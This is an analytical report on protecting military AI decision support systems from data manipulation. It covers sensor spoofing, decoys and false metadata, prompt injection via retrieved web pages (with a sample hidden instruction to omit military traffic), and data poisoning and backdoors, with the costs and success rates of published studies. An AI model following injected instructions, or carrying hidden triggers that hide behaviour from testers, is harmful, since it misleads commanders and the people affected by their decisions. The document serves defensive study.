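# Algorithmic resilience in military decision-making: protecting AI-processed information against manipulation

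## What is algorithmic resilience, and what does it protect?

Algorithmic resilience is the ability of an AI-supported decision process to resist manipulation, notice it, keep working acceptably during it, and recover afterwards. It protects commanders' decisions by protecting the information on which those decisions are based. In a military headquarters, that information includes sensor readings, reports from units and material from the internet. Software combines these into assessments, target lists and plans, which the commander uses to make decisions. An adversary who corrupts the original information can therefore mislead the commander without entering the headquarters' network.

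An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to collect, combine and interpret information and to offer assessments or options to a human who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support to the 1970s, when such systems relied on intricate decision trees. Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards using machine learning to extract patterns from large volumes of data. This change affects resilience. An engineer could read a decision tree to find out why it gave a bad answer, whereas the behaviour of a machine-learning system depends on the data it learned from, so anyone who can alter that data can influence the system's behaviour.

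### Six functions, and a system that performs them

The literature has no single clear definition of an AI-DSS, so *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it by six functions. An AI-DSS *ingests* data such as imagery, unit positions, weather, social media feeds and military chat, and links them in a continuously updated knowledge base. It *generates* information from that base to suit each user's job. For example, it shows an air defender the approaching aircraft and the units able to intercept them, and shows a logistics planner which units are likely to run out of ammunition. It *enables* users to build their own displays and workflows. It *automates* steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending a target assignment. It *shares* the knowledge base with other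 authorised users, filtered by classification and sometimes summarised automatically. It *interfaces* with existing military systems so that users don't have to retype data.

Each of these is convenient, but most also let errors spread. Retyping coordinates from one system into another is slow and produces mistakes, but it makes a person look at the coordinates.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to how the corps selected and prioritised targets, and 20 people were doing work that had taken 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use that ratio as their benchmark, but the two organisations are nineteen years apart, so the difference reflects everything that changed in between,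 including AI.

Maven has spread quickly since then. The director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command (the top-level US headquarters for a region or a function) held licences. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The officials may not have counted in the same way, but use has clearly grown. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands and organisations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day) during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against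 Iran.

Other armed forces have broadly similar systems, including Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own.

This growth affects resilience in two ways. When staff share a knowledge base, one false entry can reach many of them at once, and each may take the others' agreement for confirmation. The people whom the software replaced had also checked the data and could take over if the system failed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the loss of both functions among the risks of adoption. Pressure to cut staff and time further could "render militaries less resilient in the face of an AI-DSS failure", and officers may cross-check less because they assume the system has already done so. They do not measure how often either occurs.

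### One report, from sensor to commander

Readers need four terms to follow data through such a system. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. During training, software uses many examples to adjust those numbers until the outputs are mostly right. During operation, the finished model receives new data and people act on its outputs. A language model is a model that is trained on large amounts of text and writes by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next.

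In a hypothetical case, a drone photographs a tree line where an artillery gun stands under netting. Software on board compresses the picture to send it over a weak radio link, which *transforms* it for the first time. A server on the ground *stores* the picture with a time and coordinates. The coordinates come from a satellite navigation receiver, and an adversary can falsify them separately from the picture.

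An image classifier, a model trained to recognise vehicles and weapons, then outputs the label "towed howitzer" and a confidence of 0.87. This second *transformation* is far more drastic than the first, because it reduces several million pixels to two words and a number, which are all that most of the later steps use. People usually trust the number more than they should. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can attach high confidence to wrong classifications, and that tools to detect such failures automatically are generally still lacking.

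The knowledge base *stores* the label and links it to other entries about the same place, such as an intercepted radio call and a villager's social media post. Sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sources into one estimate, happens here. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) describes the usual method as building an "object" for each person, place or thing, a sort of bucket that holds all information about it. Pfaff also sorts the knowledge base's contents into three layers. Foundational data, such as maps, strategic intelligence and logistics networks, change slowly and give everybody a common reference. Contextual data describe the current operation. Situational data are the sensors' latest reports.

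The howitzer belongs to the situational layer, but software and staff will interpret it using the other two. A falsehood may therefore last longest in the most routine information. A forged drone picture misleads for an afternoon, but a wrong entry about where the enemy keeps its artillery ammunition would affect the interpretation of every genuine picture that came in afterwards, until somebody had reason to check the entry.

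In the evening a language model drafts the intelligence briefing and *summarises* the object in one sentence: an artillery battery has probably moved into the northern tree line. The summary has changed one gun into a battery. It has also reduced a classifier's confidence, a radio intercept and a claim by a stranger on the internet to the word "probably", so a reader of the briefing cannot tell how much each contributed.

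The staff review the target and the commander approves it. Maven then sends the target information and the fire order to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the US Army and Marine Corps use to direct their artillery. After the strike, another drone photographs the damage. Developers may later add both pictures, with an analyst's corrections, to the training data for the next version of the classifier.

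So a single report can influence decisions twice, first as evidence and then, perhaps months later, as data a model learns from. The second influence is harder to see. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with two other US agencies and counterparts in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, explains that models take their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. The agencies therefore recommend testing a model again whenever new data or user feedback is added, and handling that feedback as securely as the original training data. They also map the risks onto six stages in the life of an AI system, from planning to monitoring. Risks from the data supply chain are present in all six. Malicious modification is a risk from the second stage, data collection, onward. Data drift, a change in incoming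 data that makes a trained model less accurate without any attacker, appears only in the last two stages, when the model is in use.

US Army doctrine, as Pfaff summarises it, describes the same process from the human side. Data become information when somebody puts them in context, information becomes knowledge when somebody analyses what it means for the operation, and knowledge becomes understanding when it lets a commander grasp a situation well enough to act. People did all of this in older headquarters. In a headquarters with an AI-DSS, machines do much of the sorting and correlating before the staff see anything, and the staff spend more of their time testing what the resulting picture means. They may be better placed to judge the picture as a whole, but they are further from the raw data.

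### Integrity, and what it is not

Manipulation attacks data integrity, which is the degree to which people can trust data because they know its origin and nobody has changed it without authority. NSA's joint guidance uses a slightly wider definition, taken from a US intelligence community lexicon. It bases trust on the data's provenance (their documented origin and history), pedigree and lineage, and on their conformity with "all business rules regarding its relationship with other data". In a military setting, one such rule might be that a vehicle cannot be in two places at the same time. For data in transit, the definition narrows to verifiable freedom from unexpected change, whether by a person or by a "non-person entity" such as a program.

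Integrity is easy to confuse with confidentiality and availability. A spy who copies the drone picture without altering it breaches confidentiality but not integrity. The commander's decision is as well informed as before, though the enemy may now anticipate it. If the enemy jams the radio link and no picture arrives, availability is lost. The loss is serious but obvious, and the staff can turn to another source.

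Integrity failures are seldom this obvious. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper about banks and the European and British rules on their operational resilience, describes AI failures in which the service answers every request but answers wrongly, a failure "that presents as full availability". Engineers of distributed systems use the term "grey failure" for a component that is neither fully working nor fully broken. The paper argues that AI makes grey failure the normal case, and that rules which measure only whether a service responded will systematically miss it. The argument does not depend on banking. A headquarters that tracks only the uptime of its AI-DSS would record full availability even while its target list filled with decoys.

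The third confusion, between integrity and truth, is the one most likely to mislead readers of technical documents. If the gun in the tree line is made of plywood, a genuine, unaltered picture with a complete history will still appear to show a real howitzer. Content credentials bind a record of origin and edits to a media file, but according to NSA guidance, that record alone does not allow anyone to determine whether the content is "true". Authentic information can also be wrong without any enemy involvement. US Army units report their stocks of fuel and ammunition in standard returns that come from the right people but, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

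Integrity is also harder to define for an AI-DSS than for ordinary record-keeping, where it roughly means that a file has not been altered. An AI-DSS is designed to alter data. It is authorised to compress, crop, label, merge and summarise, and by the time a written report of the howitzer reaches the commander, it contains none of the original image data. A workable test is whether someone authorised each change and whether a record of it survives. The joint guidance takes this approach to datasets, recommending that every lasting alteration, even a resized or cropped image, be stored as a new entry with its changes documented. This works well for cropping, because anyone can compare the two versions, but only partly for summaries. A log can show which language model wrote a summary and from which documents, but not whether the summary is faithful to them, which is a matter of judgement.

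### Two readings of resilience

"Algorithmic resilience" has no agreed official definition. Engineers and armed forces both speak of resilient AI, but their meanings only partly overlap. Resilience can be understood narrowly, as a property of the model, or broadly, as a property of the data, model, staff and organisation together.

What the narrow reading describes is really robustness, meaning how little a model's output worsens when something disturbs its input. Robustness has the advantage of a mathematical form. *Resilient-native and Intelligent NextG Systems* (2025), a paper on future communication networks, treats it as a contest between a designer and a worst case. In a common notation, let x be an input, y the right answer, δ a disturbance, and f a model with adjustable numbers θ; let L be the penalty for a wrong output. The designer then looks for the θ that achieves

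minimum over θ of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ].

This means choosing the model for which the most damaging disturbance in Δ does the least damage, where Δ is the set of disturbances that the designer considered. The model's worst case is measured, at least approximately, only for disturbances in Δ, and an adversary may use others for which there is no guarantee.

Still, the narrow reading is practical. A laboratory can test a model before anyone deploys it, a buyer can write the required figure into a contract, and it is clear who has failed if the figure is not met. But the narrow reading leaves out nearly everything else in the howitzer example. Even a perfectly robust classifier does not protect against falsified coordinates, a planted social media post or a careless summary. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an article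 in The Defence Horizon Journal, also argues that improving a model's resistance to attack is worthwhile but does not by itself secure the system around the model, which includes people, procedures and connections to other software. The narrow reading also leaves out time, because its formula includes the size of the damage but not how long it lasts.

Engineering definitions of resilience include the element of time. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), a survey of AI that runs on devices close to the sensors, distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. Reliability means a low probability of failure. Fault tolerance means coping with kinds of failure that the designers listed in advance. Resilience means preserving the critical functions through accidents and attacks, with bounded loss of performance, and then adapting and recovering. *Resilient-native and Intelligent NextG Systems* adds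 that designers build in robustness beforehand, while resilience involves adapting during a disruption, on the assumption that unforeseen events will happen. On this view, robustness contributes to resilience, which also requires dealing with the disruptions that robustness doesn't prevent.

Definitions of resilience differ, and the one a force adopts partly determines whether a commander should keep using a degraded AI-DSS or switch it off. Under the survey's definition, "bounded loss of performance", a degraded system that still gives useful answers is a success. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on bringing civilian research into defence, instead ties resilient AI to a "validated envelope", the range of conditions in which testers have shown that the system works. The system must continuously assess its own computing power, energy, bandwidth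 and confidence. If human control lapses, for instance because the connection drops, a cautious behaviour fixed in advance takes over until the operator can resume. A degraded system may already have left this envelope, even if its answers are still useful.

Neither robustness nor resilience guarantees the other. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined teams of programs that learn by trial and error to cooperate. Some recovered well after a disturbance had put them in an unusual state, but failed when the disturbance was steady, such as constant noise in what they observed. Others coped with steady noise but could not recover from an unusual starting state, often because their training had rarely included one. Both failures arose partly because the programs could not distinguish situations that looked alike but called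 for slightly different responses. The study tested only learning programs, so it does not show that the same is true of military staffs.

The broad reading draws on a military vocabulary that predates AI. *Resilience*, a research report by NATO's Chief Scientist that expressly does not represent NATO's official position, defines resilience as the capacity to prepare for shocks, resist and respond to them, and recover quickly. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What Resilience Means for NATO and Why It Matters Now* (2025) defines military resilience as the continuous ability to deter and defend, and to support civil society when allies ask for it. It calls for forces that anticipate, adapt and prepare, and that withstand, respond and recover when a shock comes. It also treats military, civil and social resilience as interdependent layers.

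That account does not mention algorithms, but it transfers fairly well to them. A robust model helps a headquarters withstand manipulation, a rehearsed way of working without the suspect software helps it respond, and clean copies of data help it recover. The idea of layers also transfers, since an AI-DSS that reads commercial satellite images and public websites depends on civilian suppliers outside military command. But the account is about shocks, which everybody notices, while a competent manipulator of data tries to go unnoticed. For an AI-DSS, detection therefore has to be added to the list, and it may well be the hardest of the four.

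Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, addresses the broad reading by asking when a commander should trust the output of such a system. Reliability, meaning a good record of accurate results, is an adequate basis for trusting a classifier, because operators can in principle check whether a vehicle it labelled a tank was one and retrain the model if it was not. Reliability is a poor basis for trusting plans and predictions of enemy intent, because a plan that failed may have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can bring nearer, and mysteries, which do not. For mysteries, trust depends on what Pfaff calls "fit", which is whether the people, models, data and procedures together suit the environment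 well enough to produce useful understanding.

Fit has three parts. Representational fit is whether the system detects what matters and presents a picture of it that is accurate, intelligible and shows its uncertainties. Inferential fit is whether the explanations that people and machines build on that picture are plausible, coherent and useful for action. Output and adaptive fit concerns the decisions that result, and whether feedback from them corrects the picture. The longer monograph attaches measures to each part. For anomaly detection, staffs could use the F1 score, a standard measure that combines the share of alarms that were genuine with the share of genuine anomalies that raised an alarm. For plausibility, operators would score competing hypotheses by how much of the evidence each explains, ignores or contradicts. Commanders and staff would repeat the scoring in every decision cycle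 and watch the trend. An imperfect fit is good enough if it is better than the enemy's.

Assessing fit can reveal a problem that model tests miss, because a system can perform exactly as it did in the laboratory and still be wrong for the war in which it is used. But it leaves a gap as a defence against manipulation. Plausibility and coherence measure how well a hypothesis agrees with the available evidence, and a careful deceiver supplies evidence that agrees. If the picture of the plywood gun, the radio call and the villager's post all came from the same enemy staff officer, the hypothesis of a battery in the northern tree line would explain all the evidence, contradict none of it and score highly. Feedback from the world, perhaps a strike that produces plywood splinters, would expose the deception, but by then it would have achieved much of its purpose. Pfaff's framework allows for this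 by including accuracy and feedback among its measures. But Pfaff offers the measures as proposals, concedes that they account for fit only partially, and reports no trial of them.

The broad reading also has a more general drawback. If resilience belongs to the data, the model, the staff and the organisation together, it is hard to say who must fix what, and hard to refute a claim to have it. Turning it into requirements that a system and its users can pass or fail is a separate task. The broad reading is still the better guide to the military problem, and it includes robustness as one part among several. Numbers show most clearly how much it can mislead to treat robustness as the whole of resilience.

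### Counting the loss in accuracy-hours

In an invented example, two AI-DSS classify vehicles, and an enemy begins to manipulate the input of both at the same moment. System A normally gets 90% of its answers right, but the attack reduces this to 50%. The staff notice the problem after 6 hours and switch to a partial workaround, which gets 75% right until A returns to normal at hour 24. System B normally gets 85% right and falls only to 70%, but nobody notices for 48 hours.

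A simple measure of the harm is the gap between normal and actual accuracy, added up over time:

loss = sum over all periods of (normal accuracy − actual accuracy) × hours.

The unit is the accuracy-hour, equivalent to one full hour in which every answer that should have been right was wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Lowest accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Hours until the staff notice | 6 | 48 |
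| Loss before they notice | 6 × 0.40 = 2.4 | 48 × 0.15 = 7.2 |
| Loss after they notice | 18 × 0.15 = 2.7 | 0 |
| Total loss in accuracy-hours | 5.1 | 7.2 |

B is more robust, because the same attack lowered its performance by 15 percentage points, compared with 40 for A. But A is more resilient, because its total loss was about 30% smaller, even though the calculation favors B by assuming it recovers as soon as somebody notices the problem.

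The split between the two middle rows of losses is more informative than the total. At 100 classifications an hour, A produces 510 extra errors and B produces 720. Of A's errors, 270 occur while the staff know that something is wrong and can treat each answer with suspicion. The staff have no such warning for A's other 240 errors or for any of B's 720.

B also starts from a lower baseline, which the formula doesn't show because it measures each system against its own normal performance. Measured against A's 90%, B loses 48 × 0.20 = 9.6 accuracy-hours. Over the full two days, A averages about 79% despite its collapse, and B averages 70%. B's robustness might even be the reason for its lower baseline. *Resilient-native and Intelligent NextG Systems* points to a trade-off between robustness, resilience and efficiency that researchers have hardly explored, and a model hardened against the worst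 case may well perform slightly worse under normal conditions.

If A still recovered at hour 24, it would lose another 0.25 accuracy-hours for each further hour the attack went unnoticed, the difference between running at 50% and at 75%. A would stay ahead of B until its staff had missed the attack for 14.4 hours, and B would have matched A if anyone had noticed by hour 34. The ranking therefore depends at least as much on the people watching the system as on the system itself. B's staff have the harder job, because a 15-point fall in accuracy can be mistaken for the effect of bad weather or ordinary data drift, whereas people soon notice a classifier that is wrong half the time. Pfaff, drawing on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it.

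The measure has three limitations. It weights every hour equally, although some hours matter more than others in war. A commander who must make one irrevocable decision in the third hour would much rather have B, at 70%, than A, at 50%, while a staff that has to run a campaign for weeks should prefer A. It also weights every error equally, although an adversary chooses which errors to cause. An attack that hides a single armoured column and leaves everything else untouched would barely change the accuracy-hours. Finally, the measure needs a right answer to check against, so it works for identifying vehicles in a tree line but not for judging what the enemy intends to do with them.

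## How can an adversary manipulate the information?

An adversary who wants the commander to misjudge the northern tree line can falsify what the drone's camera captures, the time and coordinates attached to the image, the documents the language model uses to draft the briefing, or the data used to train the classifier. The adversary can also send more reports than the staff can check, without falsifying any of these. These methods differ in what the adversary must control and what traces they leave, and these differences largely determine which kinds of defence can work.

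Standard lists of attacks on AI include only some of the ways an adversary can manipulate information. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts known attacks into eleven types by technical method. These include data poisoning, prompt injection and evasion, which means crafting an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The guide has no category for a plywood gun or a forged date because neither is specifically an attack on AI, but both can mislead an AI-DSS.

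| Point of entry | What the adversary must control | Usual effect | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live sensors | The scene in front of the sensor, or a transmitter within range | A false object, a hidden object or a wrong position | Disagreement with other sensors |
| Metadata | A clock, a receiver, a file or a database field | A true observation in the wrong place or time | Conflict with other records; access logs |
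| Documents | A page or file that the system will fetch | False or slanted answers for many users | The document, while it stays in the store |
| Volume | Many accounts, transmitters or decoys | Delay, and false agreement between sources | Unusual numbers, timing or similarity |
| Training data and supplied models | Part of a dataset, or a supplier | Lower accuracy, or a hidden behaviour | Often none in ordinary tests |

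### Live sensors

Spoofing means sending a false signal that a sensor or receiver accepts as real. If an adversary spoofs the drone's satellite navigation receiver, a genuine picture of the howitzer enters the knowledge base with the wrong position, and the artillery may fire at an empty field or a farmhouse. The adversary doesn't need access to the drone's software. The most likely sign of spoofing is a mismatch, for instance between the reported position and the drone's motion sensor readings, or between the reported position and the landmarks in the picture.

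Arif describes similar threats in *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an article for The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence. They could affect radar, the software that uses sonar to tell friendly ships from hostile ones, and underwater vehicles, which false noise could lure off course. Arif also warns that tampered data from one source can spoil an estimate that combines several sources. The article gives no figures on how often such attacks succeed.

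Decoys and misleading patterns both change what a camera sees. A plywood howitzer deceives people and software alike, and its builder does not need to know anything about AI. A pattern painted or printed on a real vehicle exploits weaknesses in the model. In the notation of the robustness formula above, the adversary looks for a disturbance δ that makes f(x + δ) differ from the right answer y. In a laboratory, δ can be a tiny change to every pixel, but on a battlefield it has to be something that soldiers can paint or attach, and it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. It also helps the adversary to know the model or a similar one.

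This difference affects which check is useful. An analyst who opens the image may well not be fooled by the pattern, because a truck with an odd panel on its roof still looks like a truck to a person. The same analyst may not recognise the plywood guns as decoys. A thermal camera might expose them, because a plywood barrel doesn't warm up when the battery is supposedly firing, but the enemy may have anticipated this check.

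### Time, place and other metadata

Metadata are data about other data, such as the time, place and units of a sensor recording. Putting today's date on a genuine picture from last year may be one of the easiest deceptions. A search for altered pixels would not detect it, because the picture itself is unchanged.

An adversary normally needs an intruder, an insider or a spoofed receiver to change metadata inside a military system, but for public material a false caption is enough. False metadata has a larger effect during sensor fusion, because the software uses time and place to decide which reports describe the same object. A wrong position can cause it to attach a picture of a howitzer to another object, or to treat two reports of one howitzer as two howitzers.

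NSA's joint guidance warns that malicious changes to metadata endanger the whole AI system. It also offers a rule of thumb that gradual change suggests data drift, while abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attack. But one of its own examples of drift, an upstream feed switching from miles to kilometres, is abrupt. A patient adversary could also make changes slowly enough to look like drift. The rule is useful for deciding what to investigate first, but it can't establish whether a change is an attack.

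### Documents that a language model reads

The language model that drafts the evening briefing can use retrieval to supplement what it learned in training. Software searches a document store or the web for passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The developer's instructions, the officer's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from evidence.

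An adversary can manipulate a language model's summary in two ways. One is to supply false content, which the model then summarises accurately. The other is prompt injection, in which the source material contains hidden instructions that the model follows. For example, a town's web page about road closures could include an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for language models to leave military traffic out of their summaries.

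*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) explains why hidden instructions are hard to contain in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A filter that inspects only the user's question misses them. Models often trust retrieved material because it arrives through the system's own channel. One document can also affect every user whose question leads the system to retrieve it.

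The adversary needs control of one page or file that the system will fetch, or access to a legitimate channel for submitting documents. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) lists web pages, emails, PDF files, metadata fields and images as possible carriers of injected instructions. Instructions in a database can stay inactive until a query retrieves them. Defenders can detect injected instructions by comparing the text that the software extracts with what a person sees on the page, but this comparison does not reveal content that is simply false.

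Recovery is easier than with a poisoned model, because new answers no longer draw on the document once somebody deletes it. But the knowledge base may by then also contain summaries the model wrote from it, and the staff have to find those as well.

### Volume

An adversary can flood a headquarters with more reports than its staff can check. If the staff can check 40 reports an hour and 400 arrive, nine in ten go unchecked, whether or not the additional reports are false. The closest match in the list by Kiribuchi and colleagues is the energy-latency attack, which uses inputs that make a model consume unusual amounts of time or power. That attack slows the model, but flooding a headquarters also exhausts the staff and can make them more dependent on the software's ranking of what deserves attention.

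An adversary can also fake agreement by publishing a large volume of content. For data gathered from the web, NSA's guidance recommends relying on consensus, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An adversary would then have to corrupt many sites instead of one, which makes deception harder, but automated accounts make it easier again. Their posts tend to show telltale similarities, such as the same wording or publication within minutes of each other.

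### Training data and supplied models

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three goals. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall performance, and targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

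The general kind of attack is the easiest to notice, because accuracy falls in ordinary tests. A backdoored model, however, keeps its normal accuracy on inputs without the trigger. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the trigger can be a faint visual pattern, a particular word or a style of writing, so testers who don't know it are unlikely to include it by chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute this weakness partly to the size of modern networks, which can memorise a few odd examples without getting noticeably worse at everything else.

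An adversary can also tamper with a finished model, without access to its training data. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, warns of models that behave normally in testing but target allied forces instead of the enemy under certain conditions. The warning is based on laboratory experiments with advanced models, not on military cases. The adversary would have to control a supplier, a contractor or a repository from which developers download models. Any model built on the compromised one might inherit the fault.

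A simpler way to poison training data is to build a decoy, because developers may train the next classifier on the drone's pictures. If analysts mistook the plywood gun for a real one, that classifier will learn to identify painted plywood as artillery.

### What it cost to poison web-scale datasets in 2023

Many general-purpose models learn from datasets collected across the web. According to NSA guidance from May 2025, effective poisoning costs roughly 1,000 US dollars in many instances and as little as 60 in some, and an adversary could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. These findings come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023).

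Some image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, not stored images, so each developer downloads the images afresh. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and decide what later downloaders receive from it. At July 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets of this kind. For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images.

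In a simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. This made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. They altered no public data and found no sign that anyone else had used the method. After they warned the maintainers, those of six datasets added digital fingerprints that let a downloader detect a changed image. The six did not include COYO-700M, the guidance's example of a dataset that could be attacked for 60 dollars.

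Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles at predictable times, so a false edit made just before the copying stays in the published copy even if volunteers correct the live article an hour later. The estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way leaves out bans and limits on rapid editing, which Carlini and colleagues expected to keep a real attacker below that share. The joint guidance omits this caveat. Among 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English, with estimates as high as 25.3%. That could matter to intelligence staff, whose work may depend on languages with few volunteer editors.

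### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, which seemed to protect large models because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a lot of text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the share was the right measure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), using about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more text.

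They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations. They trained each combination three times, producing 72 models. The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the output, roughly how improbable each successive token is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion:

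420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training text. The attack worked on both models, even though the share differed by a factor of more than 20.

The study does not show that 250 documents could make a targeting model confuse friend with enemy. The researchers chose gibberish as the output partly because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training. Users would easily recognise a briefing full of random characters as a malfunction, whereas a useful attack on targeting would have to produce a plausible wrong answer in one particular situation. Anthropic notes that earlier work found more complex behaviours, such as inserting flawed code, harder to plant, and it leaves open whether the pattern holds for these behaviours or for larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent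 Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data.

A vehicle classifier also learns from labelled images, often from military sources, and an outsider can't add to those by publishing a web page. Anthropic says that attackers in general were already limited mainly by whether they could get material into the training data, not by how many documents they could write.

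The study nevertheless weakens the common assumption that a tiny share of untrusted data must be safe. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, as a defence contractor might. This time the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Its success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

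### Harmful behaviour, later training and added clean data

The October 2025 study did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. When an ordinary-looking trigger was present, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest (0.6 billion). Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned models on general tests.

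This result is stronger evidence of danger than the gibberish, but the attack used far more poison. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in the 250-document attack. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. With a rare and weaker trigger, the command then appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They did not test the stronger trigger at that level.

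Planted opinions seem to be less durable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data with text that favoured one company over a rival. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After further training on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Larger models retained less of the poison's effect than smaller ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. The two studies differed in the behaviours planted and the training used, so neither trend can safely be extended to the much larger models that armed forces buy.

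Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 poisoned examples intended to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. The examples contained only lists of numbers, and on their own they had no effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the name was present, and never otherwise. According to the researchers, the contrast with the clean examples lets the model connect the name with answering in German.

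The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour, where the rate rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, and strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. Still, it casts doubt on the NSA's suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples, which may fail or backfire when the poison is a backdoor. A contractor's dataset that passes inspection on its own may also become harmful once a developer merges it with another.

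### Why open-source intelligence is exposed

Open-source intelligence is drawn from material anyone can obtain, such as news sites, public databases and social media. Its collectors read what strangers publish, so an adversary can reach them by publishing, which leaves no intrusion for a security team to detect.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined targeting system that combines intercepted communications, satellite images and posts from civilians who report unusual military movement. Intercepts and images are hard for an outsider to fake, but anyone with a phone can write a post. A false post might not create a target by itself, but it could move a doubtful target up the list. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) notes that mistakes in this field can include blaming the wrong actor for an attack, and treats them as safety failures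 as well as quality failures.

False publications can reach an AI-DSS through retrieval or training. A retrieved page can influence an answer as soon as the software finds it, which suits an adversary who wants to mislead decision-makers in a particular operation. Publications used as training data may take months or years to have an effect, and the adversary can't choose which model will be trained on them.

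Graf and colleagues estimated how likely the slow route is to work for comments posted under web pages. Of nearly 182,000 pages in a public web archive, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages into plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to clean training data. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. An adversary would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set, which is laborious for a person but feasible for automated accounts. The estimate relies on one set of filters, and the researchers posted nothing on real websites.

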